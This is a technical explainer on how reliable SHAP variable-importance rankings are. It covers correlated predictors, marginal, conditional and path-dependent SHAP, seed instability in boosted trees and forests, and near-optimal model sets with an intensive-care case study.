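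In a simulation of drug response, conditional SHAP recovered more of the true causal genes at each position in the ranking than marginal SHAP did. The fitted model was a lasso that had left out some of these genes, and conditional SHAP gave them credit because they were correlated with genes in the model. Marginal SHAP applied to an elastic net worked about as well as conditional SHAP applied to the lasso.

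### Same order, smaller gap

In the two-predictor example, with the coefficients at their true values, marginal SHAP gives mean absolute scores of 0.399 for x1 and 0.239 for x2, so x1's score is 67 per cent higher. Conditional SHAP gives 0.338 and 0.323, so x1's score is only 5 per cent higher.

The order is the same for a general reason. Each conditional SHAP value is a weighted sum of two normal variables, so its mean absolute size is 0.80 times its standard deviation. Working out the two variances from the formula above and subtracting gives

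variance of φ(1) − variance of φ(2) = (b₁² − b₂²)(1 − ρ²).

The factor 1 − ρ² is positive for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, so x1 ranks first whenever |b₁| is larger than |b₂|, just as it does with marginal SHAP. The two versions therefore put x2 first in the same samples, the 33 per cent found earlier. The gap nearly vanishes here because 1 − ρ² is 0.0975.

The table compares the scores for the true coefficients and for samples in which the difference between the coefficients is one standard error too high or too low.

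| Fitted coefficients (x1, x2) | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.08 | 0.58, 0.06 | 0.36, 0.31 |
| 0.50, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.34, 0.32 |
| 0.28, 0.52 | 0.22, 0.42 | 0.32, 0.34 |

The conditional bars barely change between samples, even less than the bars after a ridge penalty. As the correlation approaches 1, both SHAP values approach ½(b₁ + b₂)x, where x is the value that the two predictors then share. Conditional SHAP values therefore depend on the sum of the coefficients, which can be estimated well from 200 rows, and hardly on their difference. This makes the lengths of the bars more reliable but prevents none of the reversals in their order. The documentation of the SHAP software for linear models says that accounting for correlations will "prevent any problems arising from collinearity", which is not true of the ranking of this pair.

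An analyst who concludes from the conditional chart that x1 and x2 matter about equally will be roughly right, in most samples, about how much each predictor reveals of the prediction. The chart is less suitable for deciding which predictor the model uses. If a lasso drops x2 and gives x1 a coefficient of 0.7, the marginal scores are 0.56 for x1 and 0 for x2, but the conditional scores are 0.32 and 0.27.

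With a third predictor, the two versions can produce different rankings. If x3 is uncorrelated with x1 and x2 and has a coefficient of 0.45, its score is 0.36 under both versions. Marginal SHAP then ranks the predictors x1 (0.40), x3 (0.36), x2 (0.24), while conditional SHAP ranks them x3 (0.36), x1 (0.34), x2 (0.32). Both rankings are computed correctly, but conditional SHAP splits the credit for the information x1 and x2 share, so a predictor uncorrelated with both can rank above them.

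### A used variable with zero SHAP everywhere

Marginal SHAP can fail more seriously with non-linear models. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, asked whether an analyst can drop a variable because its mean absolute SHAP is small. They list studies that use this score to select or interpret variables, including one in which researchers predicting alcohol misuse from brain images treated variables as most significant if their score was at least twice the average.

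Their counter-example has data on a two-dimensional ring. On the ring, the prediction clearly varies with the first variable, x1, yet the marginal SHAP value of x1 is zero at every point. They found the function with a linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. This method applies because SHAP values are linear in the function's values. The program constrains these SHAP values to zero on the ring and maximises the difference between two predictions with the same x2 and different x1. The difference can be nonzero because marginal SHAP also uses predictions off the ring, which can be set freely.

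A smaller case of the same kind is easy to check by hand. Suppose only four combinations of x1 and x2 occur, each in a quarter of the rows. The table shows the model's predictions, with brackets marking combinations that never occur.

| | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 | x1 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | 1 | −1 | (0) |
| x2 = 2 | (−3) | (3) | 0 |
| x2 = 3 | (−3) | (3) | 0 |

The average prediction is 0, and the prediction for the case x1 = 1, x2 = 1 is 1. With x1 fixed and x2 filled in from all rows, half the fill-ins have x2 = 1, and the average prediction is ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) + ¼ × (−3) = −1. With x2 fixed and x1 filled in, the average is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = 0. Adding x1 first therefore changes the average from 0 to −1, and adding it second changes it from 0 to 1. The SHAP value of x1 is the mean of these two changes, −1 and +1, which is 0. It is also 0 in the other three cases.

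The mean absolute SHAP is therefore 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. In these data, however, x1 alone determines every prediction, and the average prediction is 0 at every value of x2. An analyst who dropped x1 because of its score would be left with an average prediction of 0 for every case. Conditional SHAP, which does not use the bracketed numbers, gives x1 all the credit.

Training algorithms are not designed to make such terms cancel, so an exact zero is unlikely in practice. Training also does not constrain the bracketed predictions, which can raise or lower a score by any amount. Linear models do not have this problem, because a coefficient that affects predictions on the data has the same effect everywhere.

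Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as every combination of values that the variables take separately, which here means all nine cells of the table. They prove that a variable's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point of this larger set if and only if the model's predictions do not depend on that variable anywhere in it.

A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. It applies when a model has d variables and predictions between 0 and 1, and an analyst computes and averages the SHAP values on data in which the variables are independent but keep their individual distributions. If a variable's score is at most ε, some function that does not use the variable has a mean squared difference from the model below d²ε on those data.

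This guarantee is weak with many variables. A constant prediction of ½ already has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the theorem is informative only when ε is below 0.25/d². With 21 variables, the score must be below about 0.0006. The difference is also an average over artificial rows, few of which are realistic when predictors are strongly correlated.

The remedy that follows from the theorems is to shuffle each column of the data separately, which breaks the correlations, then compute SHAP values on the shuffled rows and average their absolute values. In the small example, shuffling raises the score of x1 from 0 to 0.5, the same as x2. A third theorem extends the guarantee to KernelSHAP, a popular approximation algorithm that works with any model, apart from an error term due to the finite sample.

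Shuffling shows whether the function can do without a variable. It does not show which variable matters for real cases, because it deliberately adds the combinations that Aas and colleagues object to. For a linear model, shuffling changes no score, because |b(j)| and the average distance from the mean stay the same. The reversals in the two-predictor example therefore remain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing variables and say that better methods exist.

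### What the common software computes

Most software computes marginal SHAP, or a third variant for trees. According to the current SHAP documentation, KernelExplainer takes the marginal approach, replacing an absent variable with its values in a background dataset. For linear models, the SHAP package lets the analyst choose between marginal and conditional SHAP by selecting a "masker", the component that fills in absent values. The Independent and Partition maskers give marginal SHAP, and the Impute masker gives conditional SHAP.

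Two analysts who explain the same tree model with the same version of SHAP can get different rankings if only one of them supplies background data. By default ("auto"), SHAP's TreeExplainer computes marginal SHAP with background data and path-dependent SHAP without it, according to its documentation. Developers introduced this default in version 0.47, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, has its own SHAP function. Its default algorithm is QuadratureTreeSHAP, according to the XGBoost documentation, and that algorithm is path-dependent, according to the Python package shapiq.

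Path-dependent TreeSHAP sends a case down its own branch at each split on a present variable. At a split on an absent variable, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. Only rows that passed the earlier splits reach a given split, so its weights reflect correlation with variables higher up the tree but not with those lower down. Kumar and colleagues class the method as conditional, but note that it gives no credit to variables the trees do not use.

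Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree in 90 per cent of rows, and a tree predicts x1 + x2, splitting on x1 first. When both are 1, the prediction is 2, against an average of 1. With only x1 present, the algorithm returns 1.9, because 90 per cent of the rows in its branch have x2 = 1. With only x2 present, it weights the two branches of the first split equally and returns 1.5. The SHAP values are therefore 0.7 for x1 and 0.3 for x2, which ranks x1 above x2.

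Over all rows, the mean absolute path-dependent scores are 0.70 and 0.34. Marginal and conditional SHAP both give the two variables equal scores, because the function and the data are symmetric in them. If the tree had split on x2 first, its predictions would be the same but the path-dependent ranking would be reversed. Aas and colleagues warn that path-dependent TreeSHAP can be a highly inaccurate estimate of conditional SHAP when predictors are dependent.

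### What conditional SHAP costs

Marginal SHAP needs only a set of background rows. Conditional SHAP also needs the distribution of the absent variables given the present ones for every coalition, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is usually unknown. There can be millions of coalitions, so practical methods sample them.

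If the predictors are jointly normal, their means and covariances determine all of these distributions. The two-predictor example needs only one correlation, which can be estimated from 200 rows to within about 0.014. But the computation is slow with many variables. In the gene experiment, estimating the conditional adjustment from 1,000 samples took Chen and colleagues 6 hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. The calculation also inverts the covariance matrix of the present variables, which has no inverse when one of them is an exact linear combination of the others. SHAP has warned users about such matrices since version 0.52 (May 2026).

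For data that are far from normal, Aas and colleagues propose weighting the training rows by how close they are to the case on the present variables. This works well with up to about three present variables. With more, too few rows are close and a normal approximation does better, so they combine the two methods. The shapr package for R and Python implements their methods.

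## How unstable are SHAP rankings from tree ensembles?

Unlike least squares, tree ensembles usually make random choices during training, so two runs on the same data can rank correlated variables in opposite orders. How often this happens depends on the type of ensemble, its settings and how close the variables are in importance. Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models removes most of the training randomness but much less of the sampling error.

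### How boosting chooses between correlated variables

A decision tree splits the rows at a threshold on one variable, splits the resulting groups again, and predicts the average outcome of each final group. For each split, the algorithm tries many thresholds on every variable and picks the one with the largest gain, which is the reduction in prediction error. In the two-predictor example with unlimited data, the best first split on x1 reduces the squared error per row by 0.392, and the best on x2 by 0.382. With 200 rows, sampling error often reverses a difference this small.

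Gradient boosting builds a long series of small trees:

1. The model starts as the average outcome.
2. The algorithm computes the residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and the current predictions.
3. It fits a tree to the residuals.
4. It adds a fraction of that tree's predictions to the model. This fraction, the learning rate, is often 0.1.
5. It returns to step 2, typically hundreds of times.

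Once the first tree has split on x1, the residuals contain less of the signal that x1 and x2 share, so both variables are less useful to the next tree. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that x1 keeps a slight advantage in predicting the residuals. Later trees therefore tend to split on it again, and SHAP credit accumulates on it. Caraker et al. call this first-mover bias. Which variable is used first is often due to chance, so in another run the credit can accumulate on x2 instead.

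Simple algebra supports only part of this argument. Suppose each step fits a straight line on one variable instead of a tree. If y depends only on A, and B is correlated with A, then A's gain after the first step is still 1/ρ² times B's, or 1.23 times when the correlation ρ is 0.9. But giving A the credit is correct in that case. If A and B matter equally, a step on A removes more of A's signal than of B's, so B has the higher gain next and the algorithm alternates between them, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge.

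The two-predictor example lies in between. The table shows the straight-line version with unlimited data and a learning rate of 0.1. In each round, the algorithm chooses the variable whose covariance with the residuals is larger.

| Round | Covariance of x1 with residuals | Covariance of x2 with residuals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.785 | 0.775 | x1 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.700 | x1 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.633 | x1 |
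| 4 | 0.572 | 0.573 | x2 |
| 5 | 0.518 | 0.516 | x1 |

After three rounds, x1 has a coefficient of 0.21 and x2 has none. Later rounds alternate between x1 and x2, so both coefficients grow while the difference between them stays near its true value of 0.2. Stopping early would exaggerate x1's lead, much as a lasso penalty does, but running more rounds would not increase it.

Caraker and colleagues give three reasons why real trees behave less neatly than the algebra: trees fit steps instead of lines, the variable at the top of a tree affects which variables are useful below it, and many analysts let each tree see only a random subset of the variables. Their direct test is better evidence for the bias than the algebra. It used groups of five equally important variables with a correlation of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the share of credit that went to the group's leading variable grew steadily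 with the number of trees. When they spread the same number of trees over independent models and averaged the results, the share stayed flat.

With a learning rate of 0.1, boosting takes many trees to learn the link between a predictor and the outcome. Each tree chooses again between two perfectly correlated predictors, so the importance can be split between them. The XGBoost documentation says that boosting puts all the importance on one of the two because it does not return to a link it has already learned, but that would hold only if a single tree learned the whole link.

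The random choices come from subsampling, which trains each tree on only some of the rows or variables. Caraker and colleagues report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that without subsampling, XGBoost is deterministic and 50 runs with different seeds gave identical rankings. XGBoost does not subsample by default. The paper's short example code changes only the seed between models, so on default settings it would train the same model 25 times and the rankings would appear perfectly stable.

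### Random forests

A random forest trains each tree independently, on a random resample of the rows and usually with a random subset of the variables at each split. No tree fits another's residuals, so one tree's choice of variable doesn't affect later trees. If two variables are identical, about half the trees choose each one. Caraker and colleagues estimate that the ratio between the scores of two interchangeable variables approaches 1 as the forest grows, differing from 1 by an amount proportional to 1/√T for T trees.

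Adding trees to the forest makes the lengths of the bars steadier, but two bars of nearly equal length can still swap places. It also doesn't reduce the sampling error, because every tree draws its rows from the same sample. If x2 happens to have the larger covariance with y in a sample of 200 rows, most trees will tend to favour x2.

The measured stability of forests across seeds varies between studies. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings from forests with different seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.990 on elite football data, compared with 0.909 for a neural network. In the *Local MDI+* (2025) experiments, which used five forests per dataset, the top variables for individual cases differed between seeds.

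### What the stability scores measure

In their study of first-mover bias, Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with 50 variables in ten groups of five. Variables in the same group were correlated, and the outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise. They repeated every experiment 50 times with new data and measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from all pairs of repetitions. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

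They compared four main approaches:

- **One tuned model:** the best of 30 XGBoost models with different settings, which is close to common practice.
- **One very large model:** a single boosted model with about 15,000 trees.
- **Seed averaging:** the average SHAP values of 30 models that differ only in their seeds.
- **DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP):** their own method. It trains 200 models with random settings, discards the inaccurate ones, picks up to 30 that rely on different variables, and averages their SHAP values.

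| Correlation within groups | One tuned model | One very large model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

The single models become less stable as the correlation rises, while the averages do not. The very large model is a weaker test of first-mover bias than it looks, because it is the least stable even at zero correlation, where some other cause must be at work. That cause is probably overfitting, since the model also predicts worse than the others, with a typical error of 0.77 against 0.61 for the tuned model at zero correlation.

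These scores all look high because swapping variables within a group barely changes them. If the ten groups were always in the right order but the five variables in each were shuffled at random, the expected score would still be 0.990. A score of 0.958 therefore suggests that variables also move between groups. This is clearer at the top of the ranking. At a correlation of 0.9, the average overlap between top-five lists from different repetitions was about 0.55 for the tuned model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for seed averaging. A random forest scored 0.978 on the full ranking but only 0.375 on the top five.

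The top variables in a tree ensemble can also stay fairly consistent while the full SHAP ranking changes. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models on 5,964 shipments to predict whether each one went by air. Over 20 refits with different training rows, the SHAP rankings of all 47 variables had an average Spearman correlation of 0.917 for logistic regression and only 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most consistent top fives, with an overlap (shared variables divided by variables in either list) of 0.80 for boosting and 0.76 for the random forest. Most of the shuffling in the tree ensembles was among variables with scores near zero, where it matters little.

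### Averaging SHAP values over refitted models

Seed averaging does as well as DASH in the linear simulation, which suggests most of the benefit comes from averaging independent models. DASH does better in harder cases. When Caraker and colleagues simulated a non-linear outcome with a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.811 for one tuned model, 0.857 for seed averaging and 0.887 for DASH.

The largest gain came from the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which describe the cell nuclei of 569 tumours with 30 measurements. Many of these, such as radius, perimeter and area, measure nearly the same thing, and 21 pairs have correlations above 0.9.

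| Stability | Breast Cancer | Superconductors | California housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| Seed averaging | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| DASH | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.978 |

Every repetition on these real datasets used the same rows, so the scores reflect only the randomness of training and tuning. The tuned model was the best of 30 candidates with random settings, and the winning settings could differ between repetitions. Choosing from 200 candidates made stability on the Breast Cancer data slightly worse, at 0.339. A careful search for the most accurate model therefore does not prevent unstable rankings when many models fit about equally well.

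Marginal SHAP values are linear in the model, so averaging them across several models gives the SHAP values of a model that averages their predictions, provided that all the calculations use the same background data. For classifiers, the averages are on the log-odds scale. The ranking from the averaged values therefore describes the averaged model exactly, but it may differ from the ranking of the single model that a hospital or bank uses.

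The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. DASH averages signed SHAP values across refits before taking absolute values, while the code in *The Attribution Impossibility* averages each model's mean absolute SHAP. If a useless variable has positive effects in some refits and negative effects in others, its SHAP values largely cancel under DASH but still produce a positive score under the other method.

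Neither version removes the sampling error, because all the models use the same rows. In an experiment with seven simulated datasets, seven training seeds per dataset and a correlation of 0.9, DASH reduced the variation in scores due to training by 86 per cent and the variation due to the data by 31 per cent. The data accounted for about three quarters of the remaining variation.

Averaging can also produce a stable ranking while moving some credit to a variable that has no effect. Caraker and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on one variable but not on a second variable correlated with it. At a correlation of 0.9, the second variable received 6.8 per cent of the credit from one tuned model, 7.4 per cent from seed averaging and 8.9 per cent from DASH. At 0.95, its share under DASH was 17.3 per cent. Every method ranked the two variables correctly in all 50 repetitions.

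### The impossibility proof

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of correlated variables cannot have three properties at once:

- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives variable j a higher score than variable k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of variables in an order, with no ties.

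The proof assumes that training can produce a model f in which j has the higher score and another model f′ in which k does. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two variables above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it also ranks j above k for f′. But k has the higher score in f′, so a faithful ranking must put k above j, a contradiction. A computer-checked version in the proof language Lean needs no further assumption.

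The argument is correct but adds little to its premise. If two models rank predictors in different orders, no single ranking can match both. Correlation only gives a reason to expect such differences, and even a very rare difference is enough for the theorem to apply. In the two-predictor example with 20,000 rows, about four samples in a million put x2 first. The theorem rules out a perfect ranking there too, although listing x1 first would be wrong for almost no samples. The theorem therefore does not measure how unreliable a particular ranking is.

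An analyst can describe one model and accept that a refit may rank the variables differently, or describe the typical result of training and report a tie where the models disagree. The second option gives up a complete ranking, but Caraker and colleagues recommend it for variables that averaging cannot separate.

### When the order is a coin flip

Caraker and colleagues often describe the ranking of two correlated variables as a coin flip, which is accurate when the variables are interchangeable, because training is then equally likely to favour either. Otherwise, the chance that a refit reverses the usual order is approximately Φ(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the average gap between the two scores, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across refits, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance is 50 per cent when Δ is zero, 16 per cent when Δ equals σ and 2 per cent when Δ equals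 2σ.

They checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It worked well when the gap was more than half a standard deviation. For the 674 pairs with smaller gaps, it predicted reversals in 40 per cent of refits on average, but reversals occurred in only 18 per cent. The rankings of real variables with similar scores were therefore more stable than the coin-flip description suggests.

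High correlation alone does not make an order unstable, as several of their own pairs show:

| Data and pair of variables | Correlation | Refits with the less common order |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer: worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Breast Cancer: mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Simulated loans: income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated loans: income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

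In real data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable ranking. One pair was the applicant's age and the length of their credit history, which had a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important, so the refits consistently ranked it higher.

Separating two nearly tied variables takes many models. For a 5 per cent reversal rate, the formula requires about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models. The gap between worst perimeter and worst area is only about 0.15 standard deviations, which gives 120 models. But Caraker and colleagues report that the reversal rate for this pair fell from 30 per cent with averages of 25 models to zero with averages of 50, where their formula predicts about 14 per cent. The zero probably arose because their whole collection contained 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same ones.

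The numerical bounds in the paper are much weaker than the theorem. They depend on two assumptions: that a variable's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that the first variable chosen absorbs all the signal it shares with the other. Under these assumptions, the favoured variable's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, the same formula as the VIF. In XGBoost models trained on simulated data, the measured ratio of split counts was much smaller than this at correlations of 0.9 and 0.95. At 0.5, shallow trees came close to the predicted ratio and deep trees exceeded it.

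| Ratio of split counts | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The assumption that SHAP credit is proportional to the number of splits also fits poorly. On the Breast Cancer data, SHAP credit per split varied between variables by about 35 per cent for trees with one split and 66 per cent for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues call the bounds order-of-magnitude predictions, but that overstates their accuracy for trees of depth 3 with highly correlated variables.

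### A survey of 77 datasets

To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 per cent of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the pair in the less common order. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 variables and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

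The jump with size comes partly from the criterion. A dataset with 100 correlated variables has up to 4,950 pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for the dataset to count as unstable, even if both variables have scores close to zero. Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the most important variable changes in 68 per cent of the datasets, but the survey did not measure this.

They consider the 68 per cent a lower bound because a pair whose true rate is just above 10 per cent often fails to cross that threshold in a sample of 20 models. But a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing it, so among 30 such pairs, if they were independent, at least one would cross it about 90 per cent of the time. The survey shows that a full SHAP ranking of many variables will usually contain some arbitrary positions, but not how often a seed changes the conclusions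 that analysts draw from the top of the list.

### The Bank of England simulation and the "true" ranking

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 paper by Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino, uses a simulation to compare rankings with a known answer instead of with each other. They generated 50,000 rows with 50 variables, once with independent variables and once with correlated ones. Most correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20. The outcome was a weighted sum of the variables plus noise.

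One study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, then ranked the variables with SHAP and three other methods, including permutation importance. It repeated this procedure 500 times. With independent variables, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true ranking. With correlated variables, the median rank agreement for the top ten variables typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement.

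The true ranking in this simulation is the order of the coefficients that generated the outcome. A coefficient measures how the outcome changes when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Coefficients are a reasonable target for a question about causes, but SHAP values describe the fitted model. A tree ensemble can use a variable with a coefficient of zero as a stand-in for several correlated variables with real effects, and a correct SHAP calculation will then give that variable credit. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure the drivers of a model's behaviour, but they tested the rankings against the drivers of the outcome.

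Even for the outcome, there is more than one defensible order. In the two-predictor example with a third, uncorrelated variable x3 whose coefficient is 0.45, the order by coefficient is x1, x3, x2. The order by how well each variable predicts y on its own is x1, x2, x3, because x2 shares most of its information with x1. Conditional SHAP gives x3, x1, x2. Cickovic and Serafino would score only the coefficient order as correct.

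Sampling error probably explains little of their result. With 50,000 rows, standardised variables and noise of standard deviation 1, a coefficient with a VIF of 10 has a standard error of only 0.014, so a linear regression should misrank only variables whose coefficients are nearly equal. A more likely cause is the way flexible models divide credit among correlated variables. More rows would reduce this effect only slowly. Cickovic and Serafino propose reporting importance for groups of related variables instead. Their proposal is consistent with the two-predictor example, where the SHAP score of the pair hardly changed from sample to sample.

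## What happens when one model is replaced by others that fit almost as well?

Refitting shows which rankings a training procedure tends to produce. Another approach is to examine every model of a given kind that predicts nearly as well as the best one, whether or not training would have produced it. When predictors are collinear, these models can rank them in opposite orders, and a larger sample does not remove the differences. In the main clinical application, a study of deaths in intensive care, the top of the SHAP ranking stayed mostly the same across these models, while the lower ranks changed.

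### Near-optimal models

Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a set containing every model in a chosen class whose expected loss (average prediction error) is at most a chosen tolerance ε above that of a reference model. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, or the set of near-optimal models.

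For each variable, Fisher and colleagues then report its lowest and highest importance across the models in the set, a range they call model class reliance. Their importance measure is the factor by which the loss grows when the variable's values come from other rows.

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, usually call a model near-optimal if its loss is at most (1 + ε) times the minimum in its class. They represent each near-optimal model as a point whose coordinates are the importances of all its variables, which keeps more information than a range for each variable. These points form the cloud, and its shape shows whether one variable can replace another. In their data on reoffending by 7,214 defendants in Florida, models that relied most on prior criminal history relied less on race.

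### How much a reversal costs

In the two-predictor example, the expected squared error of a linear model is the noise variance, 1, plus

e₁² + e₂² + 2ρe₁e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the distances of the model's coefficients from the true 0.5 and 0.3. Moving an amount δ from the coefficient of x1 to that of x2 makes e₁ = −δ and e₂ = δ. The error then rises by 2(1 − ρ)δ², which is 0.1δ² at a correlation of 0.95.

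| Coefficients (x1, x2) | δ | Rise in expected squared error | Mean absolute SHAP (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.40, 0.24 |
| 0.40, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.32, 0.32 |
| 0.30, 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.24, 0.40 |
| 0.00, 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.5% | 0, 0.64 |
| −0.21, 1.01 | 0.71 | 5% | 0.17, 0.80 |

Making the two coefficients equal raises the mean squared error by 0.1 per cent of the noise variance, which lowers the share of variance explained from 0.385 to 0.384. Swapping them raises it by 0.4 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a common choice, δ can be as large as 0.71 in either direction. The mean absolute SHAP value then ranges from 0 to 0.97 for x1 and from 0 to 0.81 for x2. If all coefficient pairs in the near-optimal set are weighted equally, x2 ranks first in 41 per cent of the models.

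The cloud shows that a model can drop either predictor but not both, because dropping both raises the error by 62.5 per cent. The two ranges on their own suggest that neither predictor is needed.

None of these figures depends on the number of rows, whereas sampling error shrinks as rows are added. For least squares, the models within a given tolerance of the best fit in a sample form an ellipse that differs from a confidence region for the coefficients only in size. The 95 per cent region for two coefficients corresponds to a tolerance of about 3.1 per cent with 200 rows and 0.03 per cent with 20,000. A fixed tolerance of 5 per cent matches the 95 per cent region only at about 125 rows. With 20,000 rows, most models inside that tolerance have coefficients far outside the 95 per cent region, although they predict almost as well as the best model.

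Which set is relevant depends on the question. To find out whether x1 or x2 has the larger coefficient, an analyst should use the confidence region, and 20,000 rows are enough to answer that. A hospital deciding whether it can stop collecting x1 should look at the near-optimal models, and x1 will stay easy to replace however much data is added.

A set of near-optimal models computed from one sample also reflects that sample's errors. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples (resamples with replacement) from a simulated dataset of 124 rows and found every near-optimal decision tree for each. The number of trees per resample ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of a variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the set, which suggests that a model can fit well without it. In another, it ranged from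 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model relies on it.

One remedy is to repeat the whole calculation on each resample of the data and average the resulting distributions of variable importance. In four simulations, intervals built this way contained 95 per cent of the importance values measured on fresh data, while the competing methods missed at least one variable almost completely.

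### The intensive-care study

Ning and colleagues applied the idea to a random sample of 20,000 adult patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They predicted death within 24 hours from 21 variables covering age, vital signs and laboratory tests. In the sample, 1,741 patients died. They started from a logistic regression fitted to 17,000 of the patients and used the other 3,000 to measure importance.

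Both problems with p-values appeared in the same study. About two-thirds of the variables had p-values below 0.001 in the regression. In a separate comparison of patients who died and patients who survived, body temperature also had a p-value below 0.001, although its median was 36.8 °C in both groups.

Collinearity was also strong. Eleven variables had a VIF above 2, and they fall into four families:

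- systolic, diastolic and mean arterial blood pressure
- sodium, chloride, bicarbonate and the anion gap, which laboratories calculate from the other three
- haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells
- creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, two markers of kidney function

The rank correlation is 0.85 between mean arterial pressure and diastolic pressure, and 0.74 between creatinine and blood urea nitrogen. The four variables in the sodium family have pairwise correlations no larger than 0.54 in absolute value, but each is nearly a sum or difference of the others.

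Ning and colleagues ranked all the predictors by their mean absolute SHAP values in the fitted regression, and creatinine came 14th. They then asked whether that moderate rank holds for logistic regressions in general or only for this one.

### How ShapleyVIC works

Their method, the Shapley variable importance cloud or ShapleyVIC, replaces Dong and Rudin's importance measure with one based on the Shapley formula:

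1. Fit the logistic regression that minimises the loss on the training data. This gives coefficients and their covariance matrix, which describes their sampling error.
2. Draw new coefficients at random from a normal distribution centred on the fitted ones, with the covariance matrix multiplied by a random factor.
3. Discard every draw whose loss is more than 5 per cent above the minimum. Tune the range of the factor until the remaining models cover the permitted losses, then keep 350 of them.
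4. Calculate a SAGE value for each variable in each model, using the held-out patients.
5. For variables with a VIF above 2, drop the sign of the SAGE value.
6. Pool the 350 values for each variable into an average and an interval.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) uses the same formula as SHAP, but it divides the model's reduction in loss among the variables, while SHAP divides a single prediction. A SAGE value therefore depends on the outcome and is negative when a variable makes predictions worse. The SAGE algorithm also gives a standard error, which reflects the algorithm's random sampling.

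The pooling step comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. Here, each model is treated as a study. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true importance of a variable differs between models, with variance τ², and that each SAGE value estimates that importance with an error of variance σ². The average weights each value by 1/(σ² + τ²).

The final interval is a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the value from one more near-optimal model would probably fall. Adding models does not shrink its width towards zero, because the models still differ. Ning and colleagues call a variable's importance significant when the whole interval lies above zero.

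### What changed in the ranking

Six of the seven variables with the highest mean absolute SHAP were also in the top seven after pooling. The intervals suggested that the 5th to 7th variables were similarly important, so their order carries little information. Lower down, the two rankings often differed, and the last five variables had no significant importance.

Creatinine moved only from 14th to 13th, but its importance varied widely between models. Ning and colleagues ranked the variables within each of the 350 models and found creatinine among the top seven in 19. When they pooled only those 19, creatinine rose to sixth, haemoglobin and haematocrit ranked lower than before, and the other variables changed little. A clinician with reasons to prefer a model that relies on creatinine can therefore choose one that loses at most 5 per cent in fit.

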